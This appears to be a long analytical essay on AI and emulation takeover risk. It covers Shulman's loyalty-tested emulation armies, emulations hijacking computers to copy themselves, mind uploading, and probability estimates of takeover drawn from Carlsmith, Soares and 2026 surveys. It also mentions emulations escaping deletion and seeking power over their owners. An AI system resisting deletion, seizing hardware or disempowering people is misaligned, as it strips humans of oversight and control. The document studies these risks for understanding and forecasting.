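Human conspiracies often fail because somebody refuses to take part or tells the police. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copying could largely remove this problem. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. An organisation could create one in four steps:

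1. It saves the state of an emulation that seems loyal.
2. It tests copies of that state in staged situations, for instance by offering one copy a bribe, and observes their software directly.
3. It makes as many copies as it needs of a version that passes.
4. It replaces each copy with a fresh one after a short time, before new experiences can change its loyalties.

Competition would favour such groups. They could run every worker from its most productive saved state and delete it afterwards, while emulations that cared about their own survival would try to escape. If wages barely covered the cost of hardware, the group that got more work out of each computer could outbid everyone else for computers.

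A government could use the same method to build an army and a police force whose members all had the same tested loyalties. If every soldier in the 1991 Moscow coup had been a copy of one man who had already obeyed a test order to storm the parliament, the plotters would have known in advance that the army would obey.

Superorganisms might also be more willing to start wars. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes a retaliation that kills 90% of the attackers. Individuals who care about their own lives would consider that a disaster, but a superorganism could fill the captured computers with new copies of itself. If it doubled its numbers every month, it would recover in less than four months.

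Shulman also describes peaceful uses, such as helping two hostile countries enforce a ban on a dangerous weapon. Joint inspection teams would include copies from both sides and return to their saved states after each visit, so they couldn't take home any secrets except evidence of a violation. With one watcher for every resident, a government could protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. In his 2010 seminar *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the same reasoning to any intelligent software that people can copy.

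Hanson doubts that these groups would grow to the size of the world. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that companies and countries already coordinate through property, contracts and trade, without everyone sharing the same values. A group that kept its copies identical by repeatedly resetting them to one version would also lose much of what its members learn, because an emulation that spends years learning to design bridges can't easily merge its mind with a copy that has learned to run a hospital.

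This reply is strong when applied to the economy, where specialised knowledge is valuable. It is weaker when applied to a coup, which might need only a few weeks of obedience from soldiers with the same training. Their uniformity could also undermine the coup, because an argument that persuaded one soldier to desert might persuade all of them.

### Stolen computers and stolen minds

Whether emulation would lead to conflict depends partly on when it arrives. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If an emulation needed 20,000 chips, a company with a million chips could run only 50. If scientists learned to scan brains only after chips had become a thousand times as powerful, the same company could start with 50,000. They suggest, with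 less confidence, that it may also be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would be more emulations at the start. A larger starting group would presumably make it harder for the copies of one person to dominate.

They also connect the danger to computer security. Emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their processors, but could destabilise relations between countries if processors were easy to steal. Unlike ordinary thieves, emulations could use what they stole to run more copies of themselves. A thousand emulations that hijacked enough computers to run another thousand would double their number at once, and the new copies could help hijack more.

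Thieves might also steal the emulations themselves. Hanson told io9 that a thief could torture a stolen copy for its secrets or force it to compete with the original.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research on emulation if people can keep the computers secure, but think openness may make things worse if computers are deeply insecure. The hacking tests of 2026 make secure computers look less likely than they did in 2014, although AI can also help defenders.

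Even emulations that nobody stole might have reason to fear their owners. Sandberg warns in a Gizmodo article that they might have rights and still live lives "not worth experiencing". Another question in the article is whether an emulation would have a right to run in real time. If an owner slowed one down a thousandfold, almost three years would pass in the outside world during what felt to it like a day. Emulations treated this way would have good reasons to seek power over those responsible, even if nothing was wrong with their values.

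### Would emulations be safer because they are human?

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon thinks that emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, because human motives are more familiar than an AI's. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals, emulated researchers running a thousand times as fast as people could do 4,000 years of work on AI safety before the rivals caught up. They could also watch an experimental AI more closely, because a one-hour test would seem to them to last about six weeks.

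In those 4,000 years, the researchers could run only four years of physical experiments, and they would have to stay sane and trustworthy throughout. Salamon doesn't think emulation would be stable either. Emulated researchers could develop more powerful AI, one group of copies could take over, and edited brains could "become inhuman fast".

In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, Alexander predicts that companies would edit emulations to remove their interest in love, sex and leisure until they thought only about their work. Hanson answers that these parts of the mind are useful because breaks make people more productive, wandering thoughts help them notice hidden problems, and friendships help them at work. He is probably right that crude editing would produce bad workers. But he gives no reason to think that concern for biological people would make an emulation more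 productive, so competition might not preserve it.

The values of the emulated population could change even if nobody edited any minds. Suppose a thousand people have their brains scanned, and all but one make a thousand copies each. The last is more ambitious and makes a billion. That person's copies would then make up 99.9% of all emulations. Even if the other 999 people were kind and fair, they would have little influence on how emulations as a group treated everyone else.

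The difference in speed would also weaken personal ties. For an emulation running a thousand times as fast as a brain, a ten-minute conversation with a biological friend would take a week. It could slow down to talk, but each time it would miss a week of life among emulations still running at the faster speed.

Even an unedited emulation of a decent person might be dangerous with enough power. Cortés and the people who ran the slave trade had human values too. Rulers are usually constrained by the possibility that their soldiers will refuse to obey, but an emulation that could staff an army with its own copies would not be. Someone's good behaviour as a teacher or an engineer is weak evidence of how they would behave with that much power.

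An AI with the wrong goals could still be much worse. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI would have no use for people, whereas even a cruel emulated dictator might want living subjects, or remember having a biological family. Human motives would therefore probably protect people better against extinction than against domination.

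## Could people avoid being left behind by uploading themselves?

People might try to keep pace with AI by uploading their minds to computers and then improving themselves as quickly as AI systems do. This could protect people from AI domination only if uploading came early enough and uploads could keep up with AI that was never based on a brain. If the uploads weren't conscious, or weren't the same people, everyone who uploaded would be dead, but that would make little difference to who ends up in control.

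### The proposal and its conditions

Kurzweil expects people to replace more and more of their brains with electronics until their minds run entirely on computers. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) explains his reasoning. Signals in the brain travel at about 100 metres a second, and electronic signals at about 300 million, so Kurzweil thinks an electronic copy of a brain could think thousands to millions of times faster, and would keep improving as computers did. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) quotes Elon Musk expressing a similar hope, that people can avoid becoming outdated through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence".

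Chalmers arrives at uploading by rejecting the other outcomes he sees for people. He finds extinction and isolation unattractive, and he suspects that living as inferiors alongside much faster AI might not even be workable. That leaves integration, and he thinks people who want to match AI in the long run will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely.

For someone called Anna who uploads to keep pace with AI, four conditions have to hold:

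| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The technology arrives in time | AI takes over ten years before anyone can scan Anna's brain |
| The upload is conscious | The program complains of a headache but feels nothing |
| The upload is the same person | Somebody wakes up with Anna's memories, but Anna died during the scan |
| The upload can keep up | The upload thinks a hundred times as fast as Anna did, and the leading AI thinks a million times as fast |

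Timing is a serious problem, since even Schons's optimistic estimate puts the first human emulation in the late 2040s. If superintelligence comes first, people will need its help or permission to upload. Chalmers suggests that people might design AI to value human enhancement. But if they can do that, they have already solved much of the problem uploading was supposed to solve.

### Would an upload be conscious?

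Some philosophers think that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think that anything can be conscious if its parts affect one another in the right way, whatever the parts are made of. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) leans towards functionalism. He points out that although nobody knows how silicon could produce experiences, nobody knows how neurons do it either.

His main argument is about gradual uploading. Tiny robots replace a man's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The man, Dave, behaves as he always has and keeps saying that he is conscious. There are three things that could happen to his consciousness:

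1. **It disappears suddenly.** Replacing one neuron, or one small part of a neuron, would then turn off a complete conscious mind, which seems very unlikely.
2. **It fades.** Halfway through, Dave might see only in black and white while sincerely praising the red of a sunset. He would be conscious but completely wrong about his own experience.
3. **It stays.** Chalmers finds this by far the most plausible, and concludes that Dave is still conscious when his whole brain is electronic.

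Agar thinks that a mind could fade without its owner noticing. People with Alzheimer's disease often discover their losses when they fail at something they used to do easily. Dave would have no such failures, because the electronics would do the work for him. This is a good reason not to rely on what uploads say about themselves, but Chalmers already assumes that Dave's behaviour stays the same. He doubts that a rational person could be so mistaken about his own mind. However, some people who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see, even though they walk into furniture.

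Pigliucci argues against Chalmers in *Mind uploading* (2014), and often compares consciousness to photosynthesis. In a debate with Yudkowsky, which *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013) quotes, he said that a computer can simulate all the chemical reactions in a leaf but will never produce any sugar. Chalmers agrees that a simulation lacks some properties of the original, since a simulated rainstorm isn't wet. But a simulated computer does compute. The comparison with photosynthesis assumes that consciousness is like sugar or wetness, which is what the two philosophers disagree about, whereas Chalmers supports his side with the argument about Dave's neurons.

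Pigliucci's point about materials is harder to answer because neurons grow, form new connections, and release and respond to chemicals, and nobody has shown that silicon parts could do all of this well enough. A commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies rejects several of his arguments but accepts that nobody knows which details of the brain an upload would have to reproduce. Chalmers's argument starts from perfect replacements, so it applies less well to an upload that only roughly approximates the brain.

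### Would it be the same person?

Even a conscious upload might be somebody new. Chalmers gives one argument that destructive uploading kills people and another that it doesn't.

The first argument begins with a scan that leaves Dave unharmed. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave still owns Dave's house and bank account, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If the scan had destroyed Dave's brain, DigiDave would be exactly the same, so it is hard to see why BioDave's death should turn DigiDave into Dave. Pigliucci uses the same reasoning to call destructive uploading suicide, or murder.

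In the other argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with electronics each month, so after 100 months none of the original is left. If no single operation kills him, he survives the whole process. He would presumably also survive if it took hours, minutes or seconds. Destructive uploading replaces the whole brain at once, which is only slightly faster, so he should survive that too.

At least one of these arguments must be wrong. Optimists can borrow an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit and say that Dave survives in both BioDave and DigiDave, as he might if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into different bodies. Pessimists can say that the intermediate stages are essential to survival, just as a ship remains the same ship if its owner replaces the planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Chalmers leans towards optimism. He would happily choose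 gradual uploading but would hesitate before destructive uploading. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) rejects that preference.

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that people would survive either procedure. With destructive uploading, a man could be in Australia one moment and in a computer in the United States the next, without passing through the places in between. They argue that objects don't move like that. Chalmers replies that some do, since a university can move to another town by decree and a database can move by copying. These examples show that such jumps are possible, but not that people can make them.

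Corabi and Schneider object that even gradual uploading must include a moment when a computer assembles the data and a copy comes into existence. Chalmers answers that his procedure has no such moment, because the brain goes from fully biological to 99% biological, then to 98%, and keeps working throughout. This is a good answer if robots replace the neurons inside a working brain, but it wouldn't help someone if a company scanned their brain bit by bit over several months and switched on the copy at the end.

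Philosophers disagree about whether a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and rebuilt it elsewhere from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% towards the view that the person dies. Among those who think personal identity depends on psychology, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who think it depends on biology.

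In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater (2021) argues that uploading can work only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel, in which case one person could exist in many copies. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) accepts that the individual does not survive uploading, but thinks it may still be worthwhile because it preserves the type of person. That might comfort people who want their work to continue, but it would do little for anyone afraid of dying.

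### Agar's wager

Agar thinks that people should refuse to upload even if they expect it to work. He relies on Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rule book. People outside the room think he understands the language, but he doesn't, and Searle says that computers don't understand anything either. If Searle is right, uploading is death. Agar doesn't claim that he is right, but argues that even a 20% chance, or less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

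He also thinks the possible gain from uploading is smaller than it looks. A 10% chance of $1 million and a 0.1% chance of $100 million are both worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first because a million already buys most of what they want. Similarly, by the time uploading is possible, medicine may offer long, healthy lives and moderately better brains to people who keep their bodies.

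Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, replies that nobody can live by a rule against doing anything that might cause death, because it would forbid crossing the road. According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar then conceded that the size of the risk matters, but maintained that people should take it seriously when they have informed opponents. He is fairly sure that the world is entirely physical, but wouldn't bet his life on it for a small prize.

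To see what the decision to upload depends on, suppose that uploading has a 20% chance of killing a person and that death is worth 0 points.

| Situation | Value of staying biological | Uploading is worth the risk if an uploaded life is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, with centuries of life ahead | 100 | 125 |
| Likely to lose everything as AI takes over | 40 | 50 |
| Terminally ill | 5 | 6.25 |

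The point values are invented. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some terminally ill people. He is right that it would be irrational for healthy people if staying biological is safe, but an intelligence explosion might make it very unsafe. Even then, fear of AI would be a poor reason to upload if AI could overpower the upload just as easily.

### Could an upload keep up?

Anna's upload would have to change a great deal to keep up with AI, but it could not change as freely. Developers can remove any part of an AI that slows it down, while Anna wants to keep her memories and character. Chalmers thinks she could survive even a complete redesign if it happened one component at a time, with enough psychological continuity at each stage.

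That caution takes time. Suppose that Anna's upload and an AI start out equally capable. The AI doubles its ability every three months, while Anna doubles hers every six because she checks after each change that she is still herself. After five years, the AI is about a thousand times as capable as she is. She could go faster by skipping the checks, but Schneider warns in Nautilus that after too many changes, she may no longer be the same person. Turner and Schneider provisionally recommend biological enhancements over those that replace brain tissue with chips. Biological enhancement may be the safest way to remain the same person, but it is probably also the slowest way to improve.

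Anna's values could change too. Agar suspects that most parents would be as horrified by no longer caring about their children as by being unable to protect them. He also wonders whether thought can become too fast to be conscious, since the brain's fastest work, such as calculating where a ball will land, happens without awareness. If so, uploads could keep up with AI only by losing consciousness. On Chalmers's view, speed alone shouldn't matter, because the upload's parts would still affect one another in the same way.

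A mailing-list post, *OK let's upload*, predicts that uploads, as copies of a "clunky chemical architecture", would lose memory and processing time to digital organisms that had evolved inside computers. This is only an analogy with biology, but the hardware requirements suggest the same problem, since the chips needed for one human emulation could run hundreds of copies of a leading AI model. Uploads might still be able to compete if people limited how capable other AI could become, but such limits would also make biological people safer.

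### Power without consciousness

An upload doesn't need to be conscious to be powerful. As *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* (2014) points out, a simulated mind could produce real movements if someone connected it to the right machinery. If a dead general's upload commanded a robot army, it would be just as dangerous to the people in its way whether or not it felt anything. A conscious upload could still be helpless. If Anna's upload runs on a company's server and she can't pay the bill, the company can pause her.

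The philosophical arguments therefore don't settle whether AI would dominate people, but whether humanity would have survived in a future full of uploads depends on which of them are right. Suppose everyone on Earth uploads destructively. The uploads keep up with AI, hold elections, write novels and remember their childhoods, and no AI ever disobeys them. If Chalmers is right about consciousness and the optimists are right about identity, humanity has escaped both AI takeover and old age. If the uploads are conscious but are new people, everyone who uploaded has died and left behind something like children. If Searle is right, the uploads aren't conscious and humanity is extinct.

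### Who would upload, and who would own the computers

At 20,000 chips for each person, uploading eight billion people would take 160 trillion of today's graphics chips. Much more efficient emulations would need fewer chips, but the first people to be uploaded would probably still be few and rich. Turner and Schneider worry that only the wealthiest people might be able to afford brain enhancements. If a few hundred billionaires kept pace with AI and nobody else did, most people would still have lost control of their future.

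Uploads would also depend completely on whoever controlled their hardware. Turner and Schneider mention the science-fiction fear that companies or governments could hack into people's thoughts or cut off their implants. An upload would be even more exposed, because the owner of the computer could copy, edit or delete the whole person, or turn off the power, as Turing suggested people could do to machines. If AI systems ran the data centres, people who uploaded to escape AI domination would be running on hardware that AI controlled. To avoid this, they would need their own computers and power supplies, and some means of defending them.

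Many people would probably refuse to upload even if it were free. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* gave people a story in which tiny robots replace a researcher's brain cells one by one, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside a computer. People's beliefs about an afterlife and the meaning of life predicted whether they approved of the procedure. Others might upload reluctantly, since a worker with no savings would have little choice if employers hired only uploads.

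Agar sees little chance of a stable agreement between uploads and people who stay biological. He discusses the more hopeful view of the transhumanist writer James Hughes that a democracy could treat everyone as an equal whatever their abilities. Agar thinks this might work while the gap in abilities was moderate and fairly constant, but he expects uploads to improve faster and faster while biological people hardly change. Chalmers expects uploads to share basic human values, but notes that the ordinary wish to survive might lead them to care more about other uploads. People who intended to stay biological would therefore do best to secure legal rights, and some control over the power supply, before the first uploads became powerful.

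## How likely is takeover when the steps are combined?

Nobody knows how likely takeover is, and informed people's estimates run from far below 1% to more than 75%. People disagree about the probability of each step and about whether multiplying such guesses gives a sensible answer.

A takeover could happen with or without an intelligence explosion, so the total probability has two parts:

P(takeover) = P(explosion) × P(takeover | explosion) + P(no explosion) × P(takeover | no explosion)

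For an intelligence explosion to lead to AI takeover, all four steps must happen: growth, a lead, power, and the use of that power against people. The probability of each step is conditional on the earlier ones having happened.

| | Lower example | Higher example |
|---|---|---|
| Growth: there is an explosion | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Lead: it puts one AI, or one group of AI systems, far ahead | 0.4 | 0.7 |
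| Power: the lead is big enough to overpower everyone else | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Use: the AI uses its power against people | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Takeover through an explosion** (the four multiplied) | 0.03 | 0.269 |
| Chance of takeover if there is no explosion | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| **Takeover without an explosion** | 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| **Total** | 0.055 | about 0.29 |

These numbers are examples, not estimates. Each input in the higher example is at most twice its counterpart in the lower one, but the total is over five times as large. Small disagreements about each step can therefore lead to a large disagreement about the result.

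The examples also differ in how much an explosion raises the chance of takeover. In the lower example, the chance is 6% with an explosion and 5% without, so preventing the explosion would hardly reduce the risk. In the higher example, the chance is 34% with an explosion and 10% without.

The four steps leave out a takeover by several evenly matched AI systems acting together after an explosion. In the lower example, 60% of explosions leave nobody far ahead. If a tenth of those ended in such a takeover, the total would rise from 0.055 to 0.085.

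### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about what will happen by 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands how power would help it. (65%)
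2. There will be strong incentives to build such AI. (80%)
3. It will be much harder to build a version that doesn't seek power in unintended ways than one that does but still looks attractive to use. (40%)
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. This will go as far as permanently disempowering almost all of humanity. (40%)
6. The result will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces what humanity could achieve in the long run. (95%)

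Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for all the premises gives about 5%. Multiplying only the first five, which come closest to describing an AI takeover, also gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He calls his numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Many AI systems that improved slowly over decades could make all six premises true. Carlsmith deliberately put less weight than earlier writers on recursive self-improvement and on a single AI dominating the world, but he thinks faster progress would leave less time to learn from failures, which would make the fourth and fifth premises more likely. His estimate therefore covers both halves of the formula, takeovers with and without an explosion.

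AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, and many people would now put the first premise well above 65%. But raising it to 100% would change his original result only from 5% to 8%, so the later premises matter more.

### Whether to multiply the steps

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns against this method. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 2%. After Trump had done the first four, his chance of doing the last two was 25% by Silver's estimates but 74% according to prediction markets.

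Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that make such estimates too low:

- **People learn too little from the earlier steps.** If Trump had already managed four of them, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.
- **They overlook other routes.** An outcome may not need every step on the list.
- **They avoid extreme probabilities.** If nobody dares to say 95%, a long enough list makes anything look unlikely.

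To see how much the first mistake can matter, suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. Each of three steps towards takeover has a 90% chance if alignment is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the true probability that all three happen is 36.5%. Once the first step has happened, alignment is probably hard, so the second step has an 82% chance. If the second also happens, the third has an 89% chance.

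In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares makes a similar objection to Carlsmith's estimate. He argues that someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which yields about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the question is. Soares himself assigns 85%, 95% and 95% to the steps of a three-premise version of the argument, which multiply to 77%. When he tried all six premises, he got 69% for the same risk.

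He also thinks several things must go right for humanity to survive. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. If the chances of these are 50%, 75% and 60% respectively, humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving.

Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require several separate things to happen. Advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be difficult, and people have to fail to deal with it, so he doesn't think it is artificial to split these into three premises. He also doubts that survival requires everything on Soares's list, since people might manage with less than 20 years. But he is sympathetic to the idea that AI able to cause a trillion dollars of damage would often be able to disempower humanity too, which would raise the probability of his fifth premise.

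Other defenders of the method answered Yudkowsky. One reader recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting competition often multiplied the probabilities of steps and were still accurate. Others complained that calling the method a fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it.

In 2023, Carlsmith's employer paid a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, to judge his six premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports that multiplying their median answers gives about 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the same outcome was 1%. Yudkowsky would expect this gap, although multiplying a group's medians can give a different answer from the group's median estimate of the outcome even when nobody makes a mistake. Even the direct estimate is far below Soares's 77%, so most of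 the disagreement between the superforecasters and Soares is about AI rather than how to combine probabilities.

Breaking a question into parts can also make a risk look too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how this can happen when someone lists alternative routes to an outcome. If they list ten separate routes to takeover and give each a 3% chance, the total is 30%. If each route really has a 0.5% chance, the total should be 5%.

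Vague premises can have the same effect. "The AI will seek power" might mean that it asks for more computing time or that it tries to control a country. Suppose the first is 90% likely, the second is 10% likely, and an attempt to control a country would succeed half the time. Someone who multiplies the 90% by this success rate gets a 45% chance that the AI takes control of a country, when the correct answer is 5%. Sienicki and Sienicki reject using a single multiplication for all AI risks, because autonomy or access to the outside world may be essential on one route and hardly matter on another.

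An average can also hide how uncertain people are. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 50%. The average is about 11%, although the risk is probably only 1%. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an older essay by Bates, used this kind of reasoning to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is probably below 3%. But a government deciding how much to spend on safety can't ignore the 20% chance that the risk is 50%, so the average is still the better guide for that decision.

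### Recent forecasts

No recent survey asks exactly how likely an AI takeover would be after an intelligence explosion. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) comes closest. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked AI experts about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. Their median answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

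| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is only a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act first. Their agreement is only indirect evidence that an explosion would make takeover more likely. The survey's definition of catastrophe excludes a takeover that leaves everyone alive and includes a pandemic that terrorists create with obedient AI. The rapid scenario could also happen without an explosion.

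Other surveys ask about extinction and disempowerment together. Many reuse a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard an adapted version, and *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the original question.

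| Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same, but about "unimpeded" AI | Median 40–60%, mean 50.5% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34%, range 5–95% |
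| 241 language models, 2026 | The same as the AI researchers | About 10% |

People who attend events about AI risk, or who work on AI risk, are more likely to be worried about it already. The 2023 survey covered a broader group, but it took place before AI did much AI research, so it is now mainly useful as history. Almost all the language models gave loss of control as the most likely cause, but their answers are poor independent evidence because the models learned from human writing about the same question.

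Several researchers gave much higher estimates in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee resigned over the danger. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) covered the first of them. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists three, each with different terms:

| Researcher | Estimate of human extinction | Period and conditions |
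|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, according to a news report | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Averaging these figures would make no sense because they cover different periods and conditions. The researchers who speak publicly may also be the most worried. Still, concern has grown among people who used to expect more gradual change. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

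Some surveys measure concern without giving a probability. In a September poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, but "moderate" might mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, a view someone could hold because of a 5% risk or a 50% one.

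*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) noted that experts disagreed about how likely people are to lose control of AI, but broadly agreed that the AI of the time lacked the necessary abilities. The later forecasts show no sign that experts now agree more about the future.

### The steps that divide people most

Reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own numbers for his premises. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was among the highest, and Thorstad's was among the lowest:

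| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI is possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
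| **Overall estimate** | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

All four thought capable AI would probably be possible by 2070. They disagreed most about how hard it is to make such AI safe and whether a very damaging AI would go on to disempower humanity. The superforecasters thought safe AI would be harder to build than Carlsmith did, but they were much more confident that people would contain the damage. Their low figure for the last premise is partly a judgement about values, because that premise concerns how bad a takeover would be, not whether one would happen.

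Different evidence would change different people's minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an older study of concerned and sceptical forecasters, found that the concerned group's most important questions were about alignment. The sceptics cared more about whether lethal technologies would appear and whether AI would show harmful power-seeking. A breakthrough in alignment might therefore reassure the concerned group but hardly affect the sceptics. The groups disagreed less about longer-term risk.

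People also disagree about growth and lead, which Carlsmith's premises leave out. Forethought's range for the returns to software research allows for progress that either fizzles out or explodes. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) rejected the whole argument from explosion to takeover because nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment in AI. METR has since found that AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which weakens his point about self-improvement.

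Even people who expect an explosion disagree about how quickly it could give an AI power. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that a takeover within a few weeks would require the AI to gain both knowledge and control very fast. He considers this unlikely if the AI has to invent new physical technology. In his simulation, an AI that always picks the most promising experiment progresses at most ten times as fast as one that picks it a tenth of the time and otherwise chooses at random.

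That limit follows from his assumption that intelligence improves only the choice of experiments. A smarter AI might also design shorter experiments or run thousands at once. Luuk accepts that progress could be much faster in work done entirely on computers, and that an AI might not need new technology if it could gain access to existing dangerous systems. His argument is a good reason to doubt a takeover within weeks, but an AI that needed several years could still succeed if people failed to stop it.
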